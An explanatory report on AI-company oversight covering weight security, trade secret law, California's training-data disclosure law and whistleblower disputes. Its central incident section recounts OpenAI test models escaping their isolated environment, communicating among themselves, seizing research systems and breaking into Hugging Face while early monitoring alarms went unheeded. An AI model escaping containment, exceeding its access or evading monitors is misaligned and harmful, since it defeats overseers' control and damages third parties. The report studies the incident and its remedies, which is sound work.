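The institute acknowledges more serious problems. It cannot verify what companies tell it, and it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or has disclosed little about good ones. It also warns that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. Z.ai, for example, ticked all five emergency measures listed in the survey, including a full live drill in the past year. If its answers are accurate, Z.ai may be better prepared than its F for governance suggests, but readers of the survey cannot check them.

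### Why security competes with speed

A developer also needs good security habits to keep its models from being stolen. Running a stolen frontier model costs much less than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It reported that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice.

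A company could make its model weights much harder to steal by keeping them on isolated machines, but a commercial model has to be online to answer customers. Researchers also work faster if they can copy a model and modify it without asking anyone. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. RAND argues that most work does not require researchers to have their own copies, because staff can use a model through an interface that prevents copying. But these interfaces take time to build, and a company racing a close rival may not want to wait.

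Research know-how is harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting what employees tell each other. However, a safety researcher who does not know what another team is building is less likely to notice a problem with it, so tighter secrecy can weaken safety culture.

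### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a system could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or do not single out the company.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.
- **SL4:** most routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, chiefly those of states.
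- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

The levels are cumulative, and the last two are very demanding. Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national programme to help American developers reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The first version of a detailed standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

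Developers say little about which of RAND's security levels they meet. The speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate, because the companies' levels are not public. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular abilities, and the Future of Life Institute's experts praised it for that. These recommendations are targets, which Google DeepMind may or may not have reached.

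Anthropic made a more direct claim in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its own security standard, ASL-3. It said the standard should protect the model's weights against sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 was not meant to protect against some sophisticated insiders, so it does not correspond exactly to SL3.

Outside auditors check OpenAI and Anthropic against commercial security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Business customers rely on these standards to judge whether a supplier will protect their data. A company can pass such an audit and still be unable to stop a state from stealing a model. The Future of Life Institute did not grade how well companies protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

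A detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker, but its security level alone would reveal much less. The company could let an outside expert confirm that level in private and then publish only the result.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their isolated environment, took control of some of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which describes in unusual detail how its staff dealt with warnings.

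Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that some models were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alarm on 5 July, staff found that models had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next escape began on 8 July.

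The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the breach, and OpenAI had contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. It concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

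The failure happened because information did not reach the people who needed it. A lack of authority does not explain it, since somebody at OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that the models were communicating with each other, or how much that mattered. Another team had first seen signs of the communication more than a month earlier.

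OpenAI had turned off some safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it means relying on the isolated environment and the monitoring to prevent harm. OpenAI already had a system that checked models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but had applied it mainly to employees' use of AI for coding and much less to research.

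OpenAI has promised to extend this monitoring to every task in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alarms will page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also isolating research systems more strictly and specifying who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

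The 30-minute rule is the most important of these changes for safety culture. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test should stop unless staff can show that the alarm is false. A tired or busy employee is therefore less likely to let a dangerous test continue. However, OpenAI will lose time to false alarms and may be tempted to relax the rule when a deadline approaches.

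OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but engineers who have studied an incident can usually build a system that would have caught it. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches behaviour that nobody has seen before.

OpenAI has also promised to test models for misaligned behaviour throughout development, including models it never intends to release. This partly answers a criticism in the Future of Life Institute's index. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work on its model only after employees were already using it widely. Better monitoring does not address the separate criticism that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group.

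Several outside experts believe the incident may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Nolan. OpenAI has pledged to halt development at that threshold until it has better controls. The company had not confirmed this crossing by late July, but on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved, five days after connecting that model to the breach.

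In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's and noted that it leaves out the instructions given to the models. OpenAI also asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Outsiders will also struggle to check the remedies, because only OpenAI's internal logs would show how often an alarm leads staff to pause a test.

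## What trade secret law protects and what regulators can still see

A developer can refuse to show outsiders its logs, test scores or training data without giving a reason, unless a law or court order requires disclosure. Developers often object to such requirements on the grounds that the material is a trade secret. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the information is, who wants it, and whether the public would also see it.

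### The legal test

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when someone steals or leaks it. The definition, in the U.S. Code (2021), takes in nearly every kind of business, scientific or engineering information. EU countries apply Directive 2016/943, whose definition is very similar. Both have three elements:

1. The information is secret. In the American version, people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The directive asks what people who normally deal with such information know, and makes clear that a particular combination of known parts can be secret.
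2. The information is valuable because it is secret. American law requires "independent economic value, actual or potential", while the directive requires commercial value.
3. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and eight other western states, requires information to be "actually secret". Labeling it "confidential" does not by itself satisfy this first element.

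Both laws prohibit only improper ways of getting, using or revealing a secret, such as theft or breaking a promise. Anyone may discover the same thing independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. So a researcher who finds a dangerous ability by testing a public model has not normally taken a trade secret, although the company's terms of use may forbid the testing.

### Which AI information fits the test

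Model weights fit the definition of a trade secret very well. Outsiders do not have them, a thief could run the model without paying to train it, and companies restrict access to them. The protection ends if the developer publishes the weights.

Unpublished training methods also qualify as trade secrets, including records of failed experiments, because a rival who knows which experiments to skip saves time and computing power. But a company does not own its engineers' general skills, and these may be hard to separate from its secrets when an engineer changes jobs.

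Training data sources are harder to classify. A detailed data mix, such as the ratio of legal text to computer code, could be a trade secret even if all the data were public. The fact that a company trained its model on public web pages would not qualify, because everyone in the industry assumes it.

Safety test results only partly fit the definition of a trade secret. Private test questions are valuable secrets because a developer could train a model on them and spoil the test. Competitors might use an unreleased model's score to judge how far ahead the company is. Once a model is released, competitors can measure many of its abilities themselves, and a bad score mainly interests customers, regulators and people who might sue.

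The US Supreme Court addressed that kind of loss in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. The Court reasoned that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss comes from customers valuing the product less rather than from losing an edge over competitors, so it cannot count as the taking of a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim a trade secret in a model's tendency to deceive its users just because the news would hurt sales.

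Incident records probably fit the definition of a trade secret worst. The victim often already knows about the incident, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. A technical analysis of the cause could still qualify, since it might reveal how a company builds and defends its systems. A company might have a slightly stronger claim in Europe, where the directive's preamble ties a secret's commercial value to the harm its disclosure would do to the owner's business or financial interests. But the directive also protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the general public interest.

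Even when information doesn't qualify as a trade secret, a company can choose not to disclose it. The company can also use NDAs to stop employees and evaluators from revealing it, because NDAs usually cover "confidential information", a much wider category than trade secrets.

### Why companies prefer secrecy to patents

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish the application after 18 months. In return, the inventor can stop others from using the invention, including people who invent it independently, for up to 20 years from filing.

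Patents often suit AI developers poorly. Competitors everywhere could read about a patented training method, and the developer would struggle to prove that one of them was using it inside a private data centre. American courts have also rejected many software patents since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), which held that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. A list of data sources cannot be patented because it is not an invention. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing use of trade secret lawsuits partly to this shortage of other protection and partly to competition for engineers.

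A company decides for itself that it has a trade secret, whereas a patent examiner checks whether an invention is new. A judge considers the company's claim only if there is a lawsuit.

A trade secret claim may fail in court. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it poached employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. A federal judge dismissed the case twice, most recently in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge ruled that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Most secrecy claims that auditors and journalists encounter never reach a court. An auditor who challenges one has to pay lawyers and may lose the client.

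The third element of the test explains why NDAs are so common in the industry. To meet it in its lawsuit against California, xAI has to show that it guards its secrets. Its first piece of evidence in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is that every employee signs confidentiality terms. These terms and the company's confidentiality policy treat every part of the development process as non-public. xAI also says that it gives employees access only to the datasets a project needs, only for as long as the project needs them, and that it runs simulated break-ins.

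If a developer let an evaluator see the same material without an NDA, the next person it sued could argue that it had not taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lawyer therefore has good reason to ask for a contract and to draft it broadly, because an overly broad term does the company little harm, while a gap could lose it the secret. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and a contract that protected the technical details while letting an evaluator publish its conclusions about risk would meet that standard. US law also already gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected violations to the government.

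### The case for protection

The best-known argument for trade secret law is that it encourages investment. A developer may try many mixtures of data before it finds one that works. If competitors could see that mixture, they could copy it without paying for the failed attempts, and the developer would have less reason to do the work. xAI points out that companies have relied on this protection for products as different as fertilisers and airplane parts.

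Trade secret theft is also a real problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets*, an older overview for the US Congress, put American companies' losses at billions of dollars a year and listed employees, competitors and foreign governments among those responsible. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. Without trade secret law, a company in Google's position could still restrict access to its files, but it would have less recourse against an employee who already had access.

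Keeping some secrets also protects the public, such as the weights of a model with dangerous abilities and the details of how to defeat its safeguards. If either leaked, nobody could recall the copies.

Secrecy law can even help oversight. If courts did not enforce nondisclosure agreements, a developer would have to trust evaluators to keep its training methods secret, and would probably show them less.

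These are strong reasons to keep recipes from competitors and weights from thieves, but weaker reasons to keep either from a regulator that must protect them. They still matter, because officials take jobs in industry and government computers are not especially safe. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A regulator that wants model weights should have to explain why inspecting them at the company would not be enough.

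### What regulators can demand

Trade secret law does not give a company a general right to refuse a regulator. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by federal, state or local government. The EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires a company to disclose trade secrets to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. When an agency cannot get a developer's records, it is usually because no statute lets it demand them.

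The agency generally must keep what it receives confidential. Under a separate US statute, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution sets a further limit by forbidding the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court decided how that rule applies to trade secrets. Monsanto had to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and registration required health and safety data that the company had spent more than $23.6 million developing. Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the agency use one company's data when considering a competitor's application and release much of the data to the public.

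The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that whether there was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The statute guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when the statute contained no such guarantee, or after 1978, when it clearly set out what the agency might do with the data. A company that knowingly submits data under such conditions in exchange for permission to sell its product has no takings claim, provided that the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

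A legislature therefore has considerable freedom to require AI companies to disclose information if it announces the terms in advance, but much less if it first promises secrecy and then changes its mind.

The public has narrower access to the government's files. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the federal chapter on trade secrets does not affect lawful disclosures under that act (U.S. Code, 2011). But the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

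The Supreme Court widened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store received from the federal food stamp programme. For decades, courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement six to three and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

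Suppose a frontier AI developer voluntarily gives CAISI, the US government's testing centre, a record of safety failures, and CAISI promises to keep it private. CAISI could refuse a journalist's request for the record even though much of it might not be a trade secret, because the developer always keeps such records private and CAISI promised to do the same. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, but courts have disagreed about what counts as harm to a business. Voluntary sharing can thus inform the government but not the public, who may be unable to tell whether the government acted on what it learned.

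### Secret algorithms in court

Trade secrecy can also make it hard for people harmed by a program to challenge it. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that made COMPAS treated its scoring method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program produced it.

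In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the risk-scoring program and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including its secrecy. Such a warning may make a judge more cautious, but the judge cannot tell from it whether a particular score is wrong.

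The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from defendants in criminal trials. The privilege developed mostly in disputes between businesses, where the person asking for a secret might use it to compete, whereas a defendant wants to find an error. Judges can already order the defence to keep sensitive evidence confidential and punish anyone who leaks it, so Wexler thinks the privilege mainly lets companies withhold evidence that might be relevant to the case.

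The risk of a leak seems to justify a strict court order more than a refusal to disclose source code, even though one leak could destroy a small company's only product and leave the police without a useful tool. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order.

A court can also review a decision that relied on a trade secret without ordering the company to disclose the secret. Teachers in Houston sued over performance scores that their school district used in deciding whom to dismiss. The company that calculated the scores kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, reasoning that if this secrecy made a fair process impossible, the remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores in dismissals.

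None of these programs resembled a frontier model. Most experts could learn very little from a frontier model's weights alone, so someone harmed by a chatbot would also need training records and test results. Courts can limit access to these too without refusing it. When authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a 2024 order let their representatives inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. xAI reasonably cites a protective order from that litigation as proof that training data is valuable, but the case also shows that opponents can examine such data without publishing it.

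### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires disclosure to everyone, so neither a protective order nor an agency's duty of confidentiality can reduce the conflict. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it, and the duty covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics the summary must address. They include:

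- who owns the datasets or where they came from
- how many data points they contain, with ranges and estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

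The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but has no exception for trade secrets (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. A competitor who learned the sources could acquire whatever it was missing. xAI gives the example of legal data, where most developers might use the courts' own websites but a few might also use less obvious collections, such as the legal information site Justia.

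xAI makes two arguments about property. It first argues that forced publication takes its secrets outright, because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret. Hattingh knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for trade secrets. In its second, more conventional argument, xAI asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the nature of the government's action, and the company's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI says it began work in early 2023, before the bill was introduced, and that consumers care how a model performs and have no use for technical details about its data.

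*Monsanto* helps xAI less than the company suggests. xAI had at least some warning before it released Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025, because the governor had signed the law in September 2024. Its position is better for earlier models, and LawAI, the research institute that published Hattingh's commentary, notes elsewhere that the law's retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim. But California had never made a specific promise to keep training data secret, like the one the pesticide statute made for pesticide data between 1972 and 1978. xAI can answer that pesticides had long been regulated and AI had not, but Hattingh thinks a company entering such a new field should have expected regulation.

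The larger difficulty is whether the summary would reveal a secret at all, since a company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing how. OpenAI's summary names broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and xAI's is similarly broad, according to Popular AI. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI loses little, but outsiders also learn little. A summary would be more useful if it let researchers check whether a developer had trained on the questions in a safety test, or whether an attacker could easily poison a data source by planting material that makes a model misbehave. Hattingh mentions both uses. That much detail would also bring the summary closer to a real trade secret.

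xAI has two further arguments. It says that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague to obey. On the first, it wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He also accepted that datasets could hypothetically qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes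 the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

A plaintiff has to describe a trade secret to protect it in court, which risks revealing it. Courts routinely deal with this by accepting sealed filings, so xAI could have been more specific without disclosing its secrets to competitors.

The judge was more sympathetic to the First Amendment claim. He treated the summary as probably commercial speech, because it helps people decide which AI system to use. California therefore need only show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He also found too little evidence to call the law vague. PPC Land notes that xAI used the word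 "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief, which contends that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity" and that the judge relied on speculation that the state might find better evidence later. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has still not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a supporting brief from that free speech organisation, which wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about products.

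The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the original case until the appeals court rules, but developers still have to post their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even if xAI loses, its constitutional claims will remain unresolved.

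The speech claim could matter more for oversight than the property claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling on the speech claim could endanger disclosure laws across the country. Legislators can avoid most property disputes by letting companies withhold trade secrets, as the newer statutes on catastrophic risk do. That exemption would not protect those statutes against a ruling on compelled speech, because a company can also object to publishing facts that are not secret.

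## Agreements that keep employees silent, and whistleblower protection

Disclosure laws like California's cover only the subjects that legislators thought to list, and outsiders learn much of the rest from employees. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times. The letter also says that the executives wanted quick testing to keep the releases on schedule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter in August.

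An employee who passes on information like this may break a contract, lose money or lose a job.

### Five ways to restrain an employee

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) restricts facts more than opinions. A former employee can usually say that a company is careless, but may break the agreement by describing the test result that led to that view. A company may lawfully use an NDA to keep many embarrassing facts private, but not to stop staff from reporting suspected crimes to the authorities. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US investment markets, nobody may impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

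**Non-disparagement clauses** forbid criticism, even if it is true and relies only on public information. Truth is a defence to a defamation claim, but not to a claim for breaking a promise not to criticise. American law generally allows such promises, with exceptions. In California, a separation agreement cannot stop a former employee from discussing conduct at work that they reasonably believe was unlawful. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that an employer breaks federal law merely by offering ordinary staff a severance agreement with a sweeping ban on criticism. But that ruling does not protect supervisors, and it rests on employees' right to discuss their working conditions, which may have little to do with a dangerous model.

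**Loss of vested equity.** Vested equity is a company stake an employee has already earned, normally by staying for an agreed time. At a fast-growing AI company it may be worth far more than the employee's salary, so a threat to cancel it is much more frightening than a threat to sue. The law on such cancellations is less settled. California employers cannot make workers sign away legal claims in order to receive earned wages, but a federal appeals court held in 1999 that stock options were not wages under California law.

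A company can set internal rules on which documents employees may open, which apps they may use for work and whom they may talk to outside the company. It can change these rules without negotiating, and they can go well beyond what trade secret law protects. They cannot override a legal right to report to a regulator.

**Dismissal.** Most US employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without explanation for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer cannot lawfully dismiss someone for an act that a statute protects, but the employee usually has to show that the act led to the dismissal. This is hard if the company gives no reasons in writing.

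### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. According to documents Vox published later, OpenAI told departing staff in a letter that they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The release contained the promise not to criticise the company. In at least one case OpenAI gave an employee only seven days to sign.

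The equity took the form of profit participation units, which entitled the holder to a share of OpenAI's future profits. The units were not publicly traded, so staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former employees from those sales, so someone who left with all their units might have been unable to sell any.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it all.

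Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then found his signature, from April 2023, on documents that gave the company this power, though he may well have signed them without reading them closely. The threat could work without OpenAI ever using the power, because the company had no reason to cancel the equity of employees who signed and kept quiet.

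Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return. In June it said it would treat current and former staff alike in future sales of units. According to CapEdge, Altman confirmed in August that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions on vested equity. OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements, so former staff could criticise the company but still could not reveal much of the evidence for their criticism.

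Those agreements were part of a complaint to the SEC. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that anonymous whistleblowers had made three main allegations about OpenAI's staff agreements:

- Employees had to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.
- Employees gave up their right to the payments that the SEC makes to whistleblowers.
- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law.

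The second allegation matters because the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. An employee who has waived that award has much less reason to risk a career. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

The SEC's rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, $225,000 for making departing staff waive the same whistleblower payments. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to learn how it has handled a complaint. Five senators asked Altman about the agreements in a letter described in Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. They worried that the terms had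 discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among the signers. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half of the signers stayed anonymous, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

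The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a process through which current and former staff can anonymously raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
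3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The fourth went much further, because it would let employees decide when the other processes had failed and then disclose information that the company might have a good reason to hide. The signers accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and they meant the fourth principle to apply only until an adequate anonymous process existed. A company could therefore have reduced the risk of such disclosures by setting up a process that employees trusted.

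Platformer complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is reasonable because readers cannot assess an accusation without the facts behind it. But people still bound by confidentiality agreements may be unable to supply those facts, which was the problem the letter addressed.

### Published whistleblowing policies

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on how staff can raise concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

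Anthropic also changed its agreements in 2024, after a co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. The company said it would not enforce those terms against anyone raising safety concerns. Later that year, it promised in its safety framework that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clauses existed.

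An employee who can read a whistleblowing policy before reporting a concern knows who will receive the report and whether the company has promised not to retaliate. Outsiders can compare that promise with what the company later does, but they still cannot tell how many staff use the process or what happens to those who do.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was examining part of the incident from outside.

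OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

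The researchers gave their side in a letter to the company's safety bodies, which they published on 8 October, and in posts on X. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says OpenAI was developing its policies while the work was under way. Korbak said he tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

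Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by the people who monitor them. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

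Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She said she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about OpenAI's latest Astra model, which raised concerns that its reasoning would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at the company ever raised it with them.

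More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other non-profit examining the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may help explain why the company was so worried about leaks.

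Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. But they also erase the record that might have cleared the researchers. An employer that lets staff discuss a confidential investigation with outsiders can reasonably want that record kept.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had authorised Korbak to talk to METR, but he could still have told METR or Redwood something he was not supposed to share. The company could also have found real but minor violations and punished them severely because it disliked the researchers' contacts or opinions. To judge between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared, who received it, which rule forbade it and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the same rule. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

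OpenAI had already dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over shared information in April 2024. He later said that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and believed the memo had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the firing. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* cautions that most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both thought it was acceptable to share a document once they had removed the secrets, so OpenAI's rules on this may have been unclear for at least two years.

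Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and not to develop models that are harder to monitor. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

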